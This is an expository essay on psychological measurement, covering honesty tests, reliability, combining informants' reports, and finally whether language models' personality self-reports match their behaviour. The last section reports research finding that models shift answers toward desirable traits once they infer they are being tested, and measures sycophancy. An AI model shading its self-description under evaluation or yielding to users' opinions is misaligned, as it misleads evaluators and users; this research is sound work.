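Watching how a child behaves might show which informant is right. If a mother calls her son honest and his teacher doesn't, a researcher could give him a chance to cheat and see whether he takes it. In the 1920s, the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May ran tests like this on nearly 11,000 schoolchildren, mostly aged 8 to 16. They published the results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930.

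### Hartshorne and May's honesty tests

In one test, pupils answered questions in class and handed in their papers. The researchers secretly recorded the answers, returned the papers later with a key, and asked the pupils to mark their own work. They counted any changed answer as cheating. In another test, pupils had to shut their eyes and write in small circles scattered over a page. Almost nobody can do this well without peeping, so a high score indicated cheating. In other tests, children recorded their own results in contests of strength, or were given a puzzle box containing a coin that they could apparently keep without anyone noticing.

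These tests only work if children think nobody is watching. *Time* magazine reported on May's tests of 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, where 3% cheated even under close supervision. The cheaters passed notes when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, so a visible observer would have seen little of this.

In Hartshorne and May's studies, children's results on two different honesty tests had an average correlation of about 0.2. At that level, two tests put a random pair of children in the same order 56% of the time. Parents' and teachers' ratings agree slightly more, with a correlation of 0.28, so two direct records of what a child did can disagree more than two people's opinions of the child. Tests with similar temptations agreed more than tests with different ones, and Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations.

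The correlations were also low because the tests measured ability and ambition as well as honesty. A pupil who knew the answers had no need to change them, and one who didn't care about being strong had no reason to exaggerate their strength.

The volumes also covered helpfulness. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley pointed out in 1983 that single tests of helpfulness also correlated with each other at about 0.20, but the total of five tests correlated at 0.61 with the child's reputation among teachers and classmates. Given these figures, a single test would have correlated with reputation at about 0.37 on average, so reputation predicted a child's result on one test better than another test did. This makes sense because reputation combined the impressions of many people who had known the child for months, while each test was a single occasion.

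### Aggregation

Adding up several tests improves prediction because the effects specific to each test partly cancel out, while the effect of what the tests share accumulates. Suppose each honesty score has a variance of 1, with 0.2 coming from a general tendency and 0.8 from factors that affect only that test and are unrelated to those affecting other tests. Any two tests then correlate at 0.2. In the total of nine tests, the general part is nine times as large, so its variance is 81 times as large (81 × 0.2 = 16.2). The variance from the unrelated factors is only nine times as large (9 × 0.8 = 7.2). The general tendency therefore accounts for 16.2 / 23.4, or 69%, of the variance in the total.

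The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer for any number of tests, k, with an average correlation of r:

reliability of the total = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Tests that correlate at 0.20 | Reliability of the total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.80 |

Psychologists long disputed whether traits exist at all. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that behaviour in one situation rarely correlates above about 0.30 with behaviour in another. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that researchers had been correlating single acts. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Epstein showed that the reliability of several kinds of response rises as researchers average over more occasions.

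The total is much less useful for predicting a single act. The expected correlation between children's totals on nine tests and their results on a tenth is √(0.69 × 0.20), or 0.37. A psychologist could therefore have a fairly good idea of how honest a girl is in general and still not know whether she will cheat on a particular spelling test. Hartshorne and May were right that one act predicts another poorly, but that doesn't rule out a general trait.

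High reliability also does not show that the total score measures honesty. If weaker pupils have more reason to cheat on all the classroom tests, poor schoolwork will raise their cheating scores on every test, and the total will reflect both that effect and any real dishonesty.

### Modern tasks

Laboratory tasks are more controlled than the honesty tests, but their results are only weakly related to ratings. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2013), in *Do performance‐based measures and ratings of executive function assess the same construct?*, reviewed 20 studies of executive function, the skills people use to control their attention and actions, such as holding back a response. Thirteen samples were of children. The median correlation between ratings and tasks was 0.19, and 68 of the 286 correlations were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 14, so the two do seem to be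 related.

Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern's 2011 meta-analysis of self-control, which covered 282 samples, found that self-reports correlated with different executive tasks at between −0.02 and 0.18, according to *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity*. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, by Dang, King and Inzlicht, gives a range of 0 to 0.20 for such correlations across several characteristics, including empathy, creativity and willingness to take risks. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, a task designed around temptation and unpleasant effort correlated with self-reported self-control at 0.19, while conventional tasks showed no relation to the self-reports.

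Fewer studies have examined children's own ratings. Slobodin and Davidovitch (2022), in *Primary School Children’s Self-Reports of Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder-Related Symptoms*, asked 190 Israeli children with ADHD, aged 7 to 10, how well they paid attention in class. The children also took a continuous performance test, in which they had to press a key whenever a target appeared on a screen and ignore everything else, including deliberate distractions. The test gives separate scores for attention, timing, impulsivity and hyperactivity.

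| Compared with the child's own report of attention problems | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention score on the test | 0.01 |
| At least one of the four test scores impaired | 0.21 |
| Parent's rating of attention problems | 0.18 |
| Teacher's rating of attention problems | 0.14 |

The design made high correlations unlikely. Every child had a diagnosis that required high symptom ratings from adults, so the children differed less from one another than children in an ordinary class would, and the self-report was a single question. The correlation of 0.21 also calls for caution because it is one of 36 between self-reports and test results. Five of these were significant, and about two would be significant by chance.

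Still, the children's answers may have added information to the adults' ratings. Among the 32 children who reported poor attention and whom at least one adult also rated as having symptoms, 97% had an impaired score on the test. The figure was 76% when only one adult reported symptoms and 78% when both adults did. Adding the child's report therefore changed the proportion more than adding a second adult's, but the result needs replicating because the group had only 32 children.

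### The reliability paradox

Many laboratory tasks come from experiments on how minds work in general. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. They are slower when the word "red" appears in green ink than when it appears in red. Nearly everyone slows down in this way, which makes the task excellent for an experiment. But if everyone slows by a similar amount, the task is a poor way to tell who has more self-control.

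Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain this using the usual definition of reliability. Leaving aside any shift that affects everyone between sessions, it is:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Experimenters want little variance between people, because it makes an average effect harder to detect, but researchers who want to rank people need a lot of it. The same task can therefore produce its effect reliably and still be an unreliable measure of individuals, ranking them differently each time.

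Hedge and colleagues gave several tasks to two groups of students, then repeated them about three weeks later. The students also filled in an impulsiveness questionnaire both times. These were the reliabilities:

| Measure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly pressing a key on a "don't press" trial | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Stroop slowing | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Slowing when surrounding arrows point the other way (flanker task) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
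| Time needed to cancel a response (stop-signal task) | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Questionnaire scales | 0.70–0.87 | 0.73–0.89 |

The flanker scores had low reliability because the students differed little from one another. The typical error in a student's score was only 15 milliseconds, but a reliability of 0.40 with that much error implies that the students' true scores had a standard deviation of only about 12 milliseconds, so even a small error could substantially change their ranking. In a third group, people responded faster to a large letter than to the small letters that composed it. The size of this effect was similar at each session, but its estimated reliability was zero.

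The tasks did not agree well with each other either. Stroop slowing and flanker slowing correlated at only 0.14, although psychologists use both to measure control over responses. Wrong presses and stop-signal times correlated more strongly, at 0.52. A parent's rating of self-control can hardly be expected to match both Stroop and flanker slowing when the two are so weakly related.

Low reliability cannot fully explain the weak correlations between tasks and ratings. If a task has a reliability of 0.50 and a rating has one of 0.80, correcting for random error raises Toplak and colleagues' median correlation from 0.19 to only 0.30. Dang and colleagues note that some tasks, including some for empathy, are reliable and still hardly correlate with self-reports. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* concludes that ratings and tasks seem to measure different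 aspects of control.

Researchers can also build better tasks. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes new versions that made people process the conflicting information more fully, and measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials. More trials help for the same reason that more honesty tests do. But a person's tiredness or mood that day affects all the trials in one sitting, and *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* finds that researchers may need more than one session to measure a stable trait.

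A task that ranks individuals badly can still separate groups that differ a lot. Slobodin and Davidovitch cite earlier work on the total score from their continuous performance test. When a child with ADHD was paired at random with a child without it, the child with ADHD did worse more than 91% of the time. This does not show that the test can rank children who all have ADHD. Reliability still matters when researchers compare groups, since *Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows that random error makes group differences look smaller too.

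### What a child can do and what a child usually does

Dang and colleagues' other explanation is that people doing a task are told to do their best in an unusual and highly structured situation, whereas people filling in a questionnaire are asked how they usually behave in ordinary ones. Toplak and colleagues draw a similar distinction between how efficiently someone's mental abilities work and how successfully the person pursues goals.

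A boy might do well on a fifteen-minute computer test of attention in a quiet clinic, with an adult beside him and a clear instruction to follow. At home he has to decide for himself to start his homework, ignore his phone and carry on when he gets bored. His test score and his mother's complaint that he never finishes anything would then both be right. This differs from the boy behaving well at school and badly at home, because the clinic may show an ability he seldom uses in either place.

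In one study that Dang and colleagues cite, adults high in traits such as psychopathy and narcissism described themselves as less empathetic but did no worse on a reliable test of empathy. They could apparently work out what others felt, but were less inclined to do so in daily life. If someone had treated the test as the truth, their self-reports would have looked like errors.

Tasks may also be better at tracking changes in one person than differences between people. In another study that Dang and colleagues cite, a momentary dip in a person's performance on a task that required holding back a response predicted snacking in the next hour. People who did worse on the task overall did not snack more than others.

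### The compatibility principle

Some self-reports predict behaviour well. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts an act when the two match in action, target, context and time. This became known as the compatibility principle. "I intend to finish my maths homework at home tonight" specifies all four, unlike "I am a hard-working person", which specifies none.

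In a classic 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard measured married women's attitudes at several levels of detail, then recorded whether the women used the contraceptive pill over the next two years.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with use of the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills in the next two years | 0.57 |

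The first correlation is so low because the broad question was about approving of birth control, not using it, and a woman could approve of it but not use it because she wanted a baby. Neither poor self-knowledge nor an unreliable record of behaviour can explain the low correlation, since the women and the behaviour were the same in every row.

Ajzen later developed the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that the best predictor of a deliberate act is the intention to do it. Intention depends on the person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have over doing it. A girl may think homework is worthwhile and know that her parents expect it, but not intend to do it tonight because she doesn't understand the exercise.

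In a 2001 meta-analysis of 185 studies, Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner found that the theory accounted for 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour and 21% of the variation in observed or objectively recorded behaviour. The lower figure is fairer because people may adjust their reports to fit what they said they would do. It still corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46, more than twice Toplak and colleagues' median, though Armitage and Conner's studies covered different behaviours and mostly concerned adults.

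Young children show hints of the same pattern. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* compared Chinese four- and five-year-olds' actual lies with their views about lying. When a lie would benefit others as well as the child, children's predictions of whether they would lie correlated with their actual lying at 0.37, while their moral judgments of lying correlated with it at only 0.04. When only the child stood to gain, the correlation for predictions was 0.19 and not statistically significant. Even a question closely matched to the behaviour may predict it poorly when the honest answer is embarrassing, or when a four-year-old doesn't foresee how tempting the prize will be.

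Conversely, a broad rating should predict a broad sample of behaviour better than it predicts one act, as reputation for helpfulness did with the five tests. Narrowing the question to fit a task raises the correlation, but a boy's correct prediction that he will peep in one game is little evidence of how honest he is elsewhere. Kocielnik and colleagues made the same distinction when they asked language models broad and narrow questions about caution.

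### When observation should be the criterion

A trained observer's count of how often a boy leaves his seat in mathematics lessons should be trusted over anyone's impression, provided that the observer attends enough lessons. If counts from single lessons correlate at 0.40, the average of six lessons has a reliability of 0.80. If they correlate at 0.20, reaching the same reliability takes sixteen lessons. The boy must also behave as he would if nobody were counting, which is more plausible for fidgeting than for cheating. Even a perfect count from mathematics lessons can't show whether his mother is right about how he behaves at mealtimes.

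Good informants can look inaccurate when their ratings are compared with too few observations. Suppose mothers' ratings of their daughters' defiance correlate at 0.25 with one session of observation at home, and that sessions correlate with each other at 0.20. The same ratings would correlate at 0.50 with the average of sixteen sessions, so the lower correlation would not show that the mothers hardly know their own children. The small associations that Moens and colleagues found between parents' reports and observers' records are therefore hard to interpret, since a short observation may be the weaker of the two measures.

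A good test of an ability should usually be the standard for judging ratings of it. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* asked people how well they keep track of their own performance, then measured how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. On a reasoning test, people who rated their monitoring more highly were worse at it. The questionnaire was internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.86, but it did not measure the skill it asked about. Because that skill consists of judging one's own answers correctly, performance is much better evidence of it than self-description.

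Ratings are probably better than laboratory tasks for measuring everyday habits. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* compared a behavioural task with questionnaires among French pupils in low-income schools. Teachers' ratings had the highest correlation with pupils' behaviour and school outcomes, and the task did worse than the questionnaires. The researchers had expected the teachers' questionnaire to be the worst measure of social and emotional skills. Teachers may have had an advantage because they can influence some school outcomes, but they had also seen the pupils on far more occasions than any task could cover.

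Others cannot easily see worry and low mood, so under Vazire's model the child's own report should count for more than an observer's. In these cases, a single session or task score should carry about as much weight as the opinion of a careful stranger who has met the child once.

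## Combining several informants into one measure

A psychologist with forms from a mother, a teacher and a child usually needs one answer, such as whether to offer treatment or what score to enter in an analysis. The simplest solution is to trust one informant. Researchers testing a treatment often name one informant's form as the main outcome before the trial starts. This stops them from choosing the most favourable form afterwards, but the result then depends heavily on which informant they chose. In their 2022 paper on measurement invariance, De Los Reyes and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which the effects of psychological treatments for young people range from about 0.3 to more than 0.8 standard deviations, depending on who rated the outcome.

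### Either-or rules and averages

Another solution is to count a problem as present if any informant reports it (the "or" rule), or only if all of them do (the "and" rule). In the study of disruptive preschoolers, the "or" rule would flag about five times as many children as the "and" rule.

Suppose a mother and a teacher each notice 60% of the children who have a problem and wrongly report 5% of those who don't, and their mistakes are unrelated. The "or" rule, which accepts a report from either informant, catches 84% of the children with a problem but wrongly flags about 10% of the others. The "and" rule, which requires both reports, wrongly flags almost nobody but catches only 36%. The "or" rule suits a first screening, where missing a child is worse than an unnecessary second look. The "and" rule seems to suit problems that should appear in several settings, but it misses a child who misbehaves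 everywhere if one informant fails to notice.

Averaging keeps more of the information. *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports* (De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) quotes the psychologists Brent Roberts and Avshalom Caspi, who compared two informants to a questionnaire with two items and recommended, "Use more judges." By the Spearman-Brown formula, about ten informants who correlate at 0.28 would give an average with a reliability of 0.80. But the formula treats everything the informants don't share as noise, and it doesn't identify what they have in common. If ten relatives all see the child at home, their average would be a very reliable measure of how the child seems there, but not necessarily elsewhere.

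### The satellite model

In Kraemer, Measelle and colleagues (2003), in *A New Approach to Integrating Data From Multiple Informants in Psychiatric Assessment*, the choice of informants matters more than their number. Psychologists call the proposal the satellite model, because a navigation device also needs signals from satellites in different places. The model treats each report as a sum:

report = trait + setting + perspective + error

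The trait is what the child is like in every setting. The setting part of a report is specific to the place where the informant sees the child, and the perspective part comes from whether the informant is reporting on themselves or on someone else.

The researcher first decides which settings and perspectives are likely to change the reports most. For a young child, the settings might be home and elsewhere, and the perspectives self and other. The researcher then chooses informants whose reports can be compared between settings from the same perspective, and between perspectives on the same setting. The minimum number of informants is the number of settings plus the number of perspectives, minus one, which is three here. A mother, a teacher and the child would be enough, but replacing the child with the father would leave no self-report.

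Ignoring error, suppose a boy's trait score is 9. Being at home adds 4 points and being at school subtracts 4. Other people's reports are 1 point too high, and his own are 1 point too low. He sees himself in both settings, so the setting effects cancel out in his report.

- Mother: 9 + 4 + 1 = 14
- Teacher: 9 − 4 + 1 = 6
- Boy: 9 − 1 = 8

A psychologist who knows the model but sees only the scores 14, 6 and 8 can calculate the trait score and both effects. The setting effect is half the difference between the mother's and teacher's scores, or 4. The two adults' scores average 10, 2 points above the boy's own score, and the perspective effect is half that gap, or 1. Subtracting it from the adults' average gives a trait score of 9.

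If the father replaced the boy as an informant and also gave a score of 14, the average of the three reports would be 11.3. Nobody could then distinguish a trait score of 10 with no perspective effect from a trait score of 9 with an effect of 1. Adding more relatives from the same home would only pull the average closer to 14.

An informant must also represent the intended setting. Giannakopoulos and Prassou warn against assuming that one secondary-school teacher's report describes an adolescent's behaviour throughout the school, because subjects and classrooms differ.

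Real reports contain error, so Kraemer and colleagues estimate the parts with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the three reports that varies most between children, then the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and then a third sum uncorrelated with both. If the informants are well chosen, all three reports should have weights of the same sign in the first sum, which the researchers take as the measure of the trait. One of the other sums should contrast reports from home with reports from elsewhere, and the other should contrast self-reports with reports by other people.

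When three reports all correlate positively, the first principal component weights them in the same direction, and each of the other two must weight some reports positively and others negatively. Because arithmetic guarantees some contrast between reports, a component that contrasts a mother's report with a teacher's doesn't necessarily measure the effect of setting.

### Setting or shared bias

Suppose the trait accounts for 0.20 of the variance in each adult's ratings, setting for 0.30, perspective for 0.10 and error for 0.40, and these parts are unrelated. The correlation between two informants' ratings is then the sum of the parts they share. Two parents share the trait, setting and perspective, so their ratings correlate at 0.60. A parent and a teacher share only the trait and perspective, so their ratings correlate at 0.30. The 1987 meta-analysis found almost the same values, 0.60 and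 0.27.

With these shares, the trait makes up 20% of the variation in one parent's score, 25% in the average of two parents' scores, and 31% in the average of a parent's and a teacher's. Averaging scores from any number of adults who see the child only at home could never raise the trait's share above a third, because only the error cancels out.

Now suppose that part of what the parents have in common is a biased opinion of their child, not the child's behaviour at home. Part of the setting share then becomes household bias:

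| Share of variance in a parent's rating | No bias | Some bias | All bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Behaviour particular to home | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Bias common to the household | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Perspective | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Resulting correlations** | | | |
| Two parents | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Parent and teacher | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
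| Parent and a perfect record of behaviour at home | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The correlations between informants are identical in all three columns, so they can't show whether the parents agree because of the setting or because of bias, however many families take part. An independent record of behaviour at home could show which it is. Adding the child's own report would not solve the problem if the child has absorbed the family's opinion.

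*Measuring Context-Specific and Cross-Contextual Components of Hierarchical Constructs* (2011) proposes a hybrid model that treats the child's behaviour in one setting and the informant's view of it as a single source of variation. This avoids claiming more than the ratings can show, but the resulting score may still contain bias.

### Testing the satellite model against other measures

Charamut and colleagues tested whether the model's three components measure what their names suggest. They studied 134 adolescents aged 14 or 15, 45 of whom had answered advertisements for a free assessment of social anxiety. The adolescents, their parents and the untrained observers all completed six surveys on social anxiety and related problems such as depression. The observers, who had watched only the staged meetings with supposed peers, represented the setting outside the home. The researchers analysed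 each survey separately, then added up the six scores for each component.

They compared the totals with trained observers' ratings of anxiety and social skill, parents' reports of conflict at home, and adolescents' reports of how tense they felt at rest. These were the correlations:

| Component | Observed anxiety | Observed social skill | Conflict at home (parent) | Tension at rest (adolescent) |
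|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.51 | −0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Setting | 0.24 | −0.28 | −0.27 | 0.02 |
| Perspective | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.25 | −0.27 |

A high setting score means the untrained observer reported more problems than the parent. A high perspective score means the parent and observer reported more problems than the adolescent. Most results matched the researchers' predictions. For example, adolescents whose problems showed more outside the home also looked more anxious to the trained observers, and adding the setting score raised the explained variation in observed anxiety from 26% to 32%. The trait score was related to tension at rest, which the researchers had not predicted.

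The test was less independent than it looks. The trained observers rated the same social situations that the untrained observers had watched on video, so an adolescent who was nervous that day would look anxious to both. The reports of conflict and tension came from the same parents and adolescents whose surveys were used to build the components. A parent with a bleak outlook could report more problems in the child and more conflict at home, which would produce the same correlations with the setting and perspective scores.

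The meaning of the components also varied somewhat between surveys. On the depression survey, the untrained observers' ratings were unrelated to the parents' (a correlation of 0.003). The setting component correlated at 0.96 with the observer's rating and only −0.27 with the parent's, so it was little more than the observer's rating.

On one of the social anxiety surveys, by contrast, the three reports counted almost equally towards the trait score. Based on the published figures, this score would correlate at over 0.99 with a plain average of the three. De Los Reyes and colleagues cite a study in which the satellite approach predicted observed behaviour well beyond an average of reports. When the weights are this even, any such advantage must come from the choice of informants or from also using the other two components.

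### Converging, diverging and compensating operations

In their 2013 paper, De Los Reyes and colleagues point out an inconsistency in how researchers use multiple reports. They justify collecting them by saying that each informant sees something different, and then analyse them with methods that treat the differences as error. The paper's operations triad model distinguishes three situations, where "operations" means ways of measuring:

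- **Converging operations:** the informants' reports lead to the same conclusion.
- **Diverging operations:** the reports lead to different conclusions because the behaviour itself varies, for example between home and school, and the informants pick this up.
- **Compensating operations:** the reports lead to different conclusions because of a fault in the measures or the informants, such as an unreliable form or a biased rater.

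Under the model, researchers predict which of these they expect before they collect data, so that they can't later choose whichever explanation suits them. For example, after a trial of a course that teaches parents to handle tantrums, parents might report fewer tantrums while teachers report no change. If the course changed only how children behave at home, this is a case of diverging operations, and recordings made at home should show the improvement. If parents reported fewer tantrums only because they expected the course to work, it is a case of compensating operations, and the recordings should show no change.

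The recordings, or any other test, have to come from outside the model. The model also describes a study's findings better than it describes one child, because a ten-point gap between a mother's and a teacher's ratings could partly reflect a real difference and partly reflect bias.

### The dispute over measurement invariance

In their 2022 paper, De Los Reyes and colleagues object to testing for measurement invariance between informants. The usual test assumes that each answer depends on the level of the underlying problem:

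answer = starting point + slope × problem level + error

An item is invariant between parents and teachers if it has the same starting point and the same slope for both. Researchers first let these values differ, then force the slopes to be equal, then the starting points too, and check after each restriction whether the model fits the data clearly worse. If parents score "disobedient" 0.4 points higher than teachers at the same problem level, the starting points differ, and some of the gap between parents' and teachers' average scores comes from how the item works for each group.

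De Los Reyes and colleagues base their objection on a definition by the psychologist Roger Millsap, who wrote that a measure should work the same way across conditions that are irrelevant to what it measures. If a question in a law school entrance exam is harder for one ethnic group than for another of equal ability, it is biased and the examiners should remove it. But home and school are relevant to a child's aggression, and researchers ask both parents and teachers because they see the child in different settings. If a researcher deletes the items that work differently for parents and teachers, the shortened form may miss children who are aggressive only at home.

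The paper lists 12 studies that used such tests on informants' reports and calls for a moratorium on using the tests to detect discrepancies. The moratorium would end only if research showed that the overwhelming majority of what is unique to each informant's report is a measurement fault.

The test is still worth running because it does not require informants to agree about the child. The researcher can estimate one problem level from the parent's answers and another from the teacher's. Those two levels can correlate at only 0.28 across children even if every item works identically for both informants. An item fails when it relates to the rest of the form differently for parents than for teachers. "Restless" could fail, for example, if teachers tick it for children who leave their seats and parents tick it for children who won't settle at bedtime.

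The invariance test is especially useful for comparing averages. In Rescorla and colleagues' study, parents gave higher average scores than teachers. Without checking invariance, nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from children's behaviour and how much from differences in how parents and teachers use the form.

De Los Reyes and colleagues are right that researchers should not delete an item just because it fails the test. The test doesn't show why the item failed. Homes may offer more chances to disobey, or parents may be quicker to call something disobedience. But a researcher can keep the item and investigate. De Los Reyes and colleagues also set uneven standards of proof. They would allow the test only if nearly all discrepancies were faults, but they require much less proof of situational specificity.

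### Why difference scores mislead

Researchers who want to study disagreement sometimes subtract one informant's score from the other's. The difference doesn't show the overall level of problems. If a mother rates her son's problems at 20 and he rates them at 10, the gap is the same as for another mother and son who give ratings of 12 and 2, although the first boy has many more problems by both accounts. The gap is also usually less reliable than the scores themselves.

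A worse problem arises when researchers correlate the gap with an outcome. If the two informants' scores are equally spread out, then

r(gap, outcome) = [r(mother, outcome) − r(child, outcome)] / √(2 × [1 − r(mother, child)])

Suppose mothers' ratings correlate at 0.40 with later trouble at school, children's own ratings correlate at 0.10 with it, and the two ratings correlate at 0.28 with each other. The gap between them, the mother's rating minus the child's, then correlates at 0.25 with trouble at school. This correlation appears simply because mothers' ratings predict trouble better, but a researcher might conclude from it that disagreement in the family harms children. If both ratings correlated at 0.40 with trouble, the gap would not correlate with it, although the two ratings together would correlate at 0.50 with it.

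The gap between two informants' scores is influenced more by the informant whose scores vary more. Converting each informant's scores to standard deviations from that informant's average removes this imbalance, but also removes any difference between the averages, such as parents generally reporting fewer problems than adolescents.

De Los Reyes and colleagues recommend polynomial regression instead, which enters both reports (here M for the mother and C for the child) as separate predictors, along with their squares and their product:

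outcome = a + b₁M + b₂C + b₃M² + b₄MC + b₅C²

A difference score is the special case in which b₂ equals −b₁ and the last three terms are zero, and researchers can test whether the data fit that restriction. The product term shows whether a mother's high rating predicts something different when the child's rating is also high. Such effects are hard to detect in small samples. The paper also recommends latent class analysis to group families by their patterns of agreement.

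### Comparing the methods in a clinic

More complicated ways of combining ratings do not necessarily help clinicians. *Systematic Integration of Multi-Informant Externalizing Ratings in Clinical Settings* (Aitken, Plamondon and colleagues, 2023) compared five methods in 2,264 young people aged 6 to 18 who had been referred to a Canadian hospital for mental health care. Parents, teachers and the young people themselves rated attention problems, rule-breaking and aggression.

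One method took the highest rating on each scale, which is the "or" rule applied to scores. Another kept a separate total for each informant. The other three used a statistical model that starts from the parent's ratings and adds what is specific to the ratings from the teacher and the young person. Two of these also adjusted for age and sex.

Keeping three separate totals predicted clinical outcomes as well as or better than every other method. Its clearest advantage was in predicting how much the problems impaired daily life, where the highest-rating method did worst. All five methods only weakly predicted whether the young person had more than one psychiatric diagnosis and how many times they came to the hospital, and the differences between methods were within the margin of error. With separate totals, the informants had these weights, on a scale where 0 means that a rating adds nothing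 to the other two:

| Rating by | Impairment | More than one diagnosis | Number of hospital contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Teacher | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Young person | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The parent's large weight for impairment is partly circular, because the parent also rated the impairment. Many forms were also missing. Parents rated 2,095 of the young people, but teachers rated only 1,192, and only 1,015 rated themselves. Aitken and colleagues did not test the satellite model, so their results don't count against it. Their statistical model used the parent's ratings as the reference point instead of estimating what all three informants had in common, and it fitted the data only moderately well.

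Separate totals leave the clinician with three numbers, and the best way to weight them depends on the question. The young person's rating helped to predict hospital contacts but the teacher's did not, while the reverse was true for a second diagnosis.

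## Language models' questionnaire answers compared with their behaviour

Recent language models describe themselves very consistently when questioned repeatedly. Contreras compared each model's scores from its first 15 rounds of answers with those from its last 15. On all five scales of the new questionnaire, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.965 or higher across the 25 models. When Hedge and colleagues gave students impulsiveness scales twice, the reliabilities were lower, at 0.70 to 0.89.

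A model's questionnaire answers can be consistent but inaccurate. Training could teach it to describe itself as careful every time, even if its replies were careless. To find out whether the answers are accurate, researchers have to compare them with the model's behaviour.

### How post-training changes the answers

Han and colleagues gave base and post-trained models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control one's own behaviour and pursue goals. The post-trained models' answers varied about 40% less than the base models' on the Big Five traits and 45% less on self-regulation. The variation fell significantly on every trait except agreeableness. Post-trained models also rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic.

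Post-trained models' answers were also more consistent with one another than base models' answers. When post-trained models reported more self-regulation, they also reported more conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness and less neuroticism, much as people do. In base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness clearly rose with self-regulation.

Being calm, friendly, curious and disciplined are all desirable in an assistant. If post-training teaches a model to describe itself as a good assistant, its ratings on these traits will rise together whether or not its behaviour changes. This would explain the pattern more simply than a developing personality would.

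### Biases in the answers

A person who agrees with "I am extraverted" usually disagrees with "I am introverted". The 2023 paper *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that models often agreed with both. Their answers also did not group into the five traits found in human data. People's answers about talkativeness and energy, for example, tend to rise and fall together, so psychologists add them into one extraversion score. Without that pattern, a model's extraversion score combines answers that may have little in common.

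Models still tend to agree with questionnaire statements, though they have changed a great deal since 2023. When Contreras gave the Big Five Inventory to 25 models in March 2026, the full extraversion scale had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.17. Contreras attributes this to models agreeing too readily with statements describing introverts as well as those describing extraverts, and therefore used only the extravert statements.

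Models also give answers that make them look good. Contreras cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers moved towards the desirable end of each Big Five trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more questions. The shift was larger in more capable models. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes this shift as a response to being evaluated, since it occurred once a model could infer that it was taking a test. It still concludes that personality tests for language models have support as valid and reliable measures. Contreras asked each question in a new conversation, which stops questions from accumulating, but a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 5 still looks like a test.

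The format of a question also affects models' answers. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave tests of sexism, racism and moral values to 17 models. Rewording the statements slightly or changing the punctuation made little difference to the answers. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers, especially in two small models, although it hardly affects people's answers.

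Contreras found a more serious problem by measuring the same tendencies with two kinds of self-report. In one, models rated statements about themselves. In the other, they read an imagined request from a user and chose which of four replies they would give. The models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07, so one kind of self-report doesn't even predict the other. Each model is still highly consistent when researchers repeat exactly the same question.

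### Personality scores and five measures of behaviour

Han and colleagues next tested whether self-reports predict behaviour in 12 post-trained models. The card game described earlier measured risk-taking. In a second task, which measured stereotyping, the model assigned words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two groups, for example Black or White people. The score measured how unevenly it distributed the pleasant and unpleasant words.

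In the honesty task, the model answered a factual question in one word and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. It then received the question again with its answer and rated its confidence a second time. Comparing the first rating with the model's accuracy shows whether it is overconfident, and comparing the two ratings shows whether its confidence is stable. Half of the questions contained invented names or things, which can lead a model to claim knowledge that nobody could have.

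The last task measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. The model gave a yes-or-no answer to each moral dilemma, then answered the same dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The score was the proportion of dilemmas on which the model changed its answer.

Han and colleagues used earlier research on people to predict how each trait should relate to each task. For example, agreeable people should be more sycophantic, and people with more self-regulation should take fewer risks. The researchers then tested these links separately within each model, across different instructions, temperatures and repetitions. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

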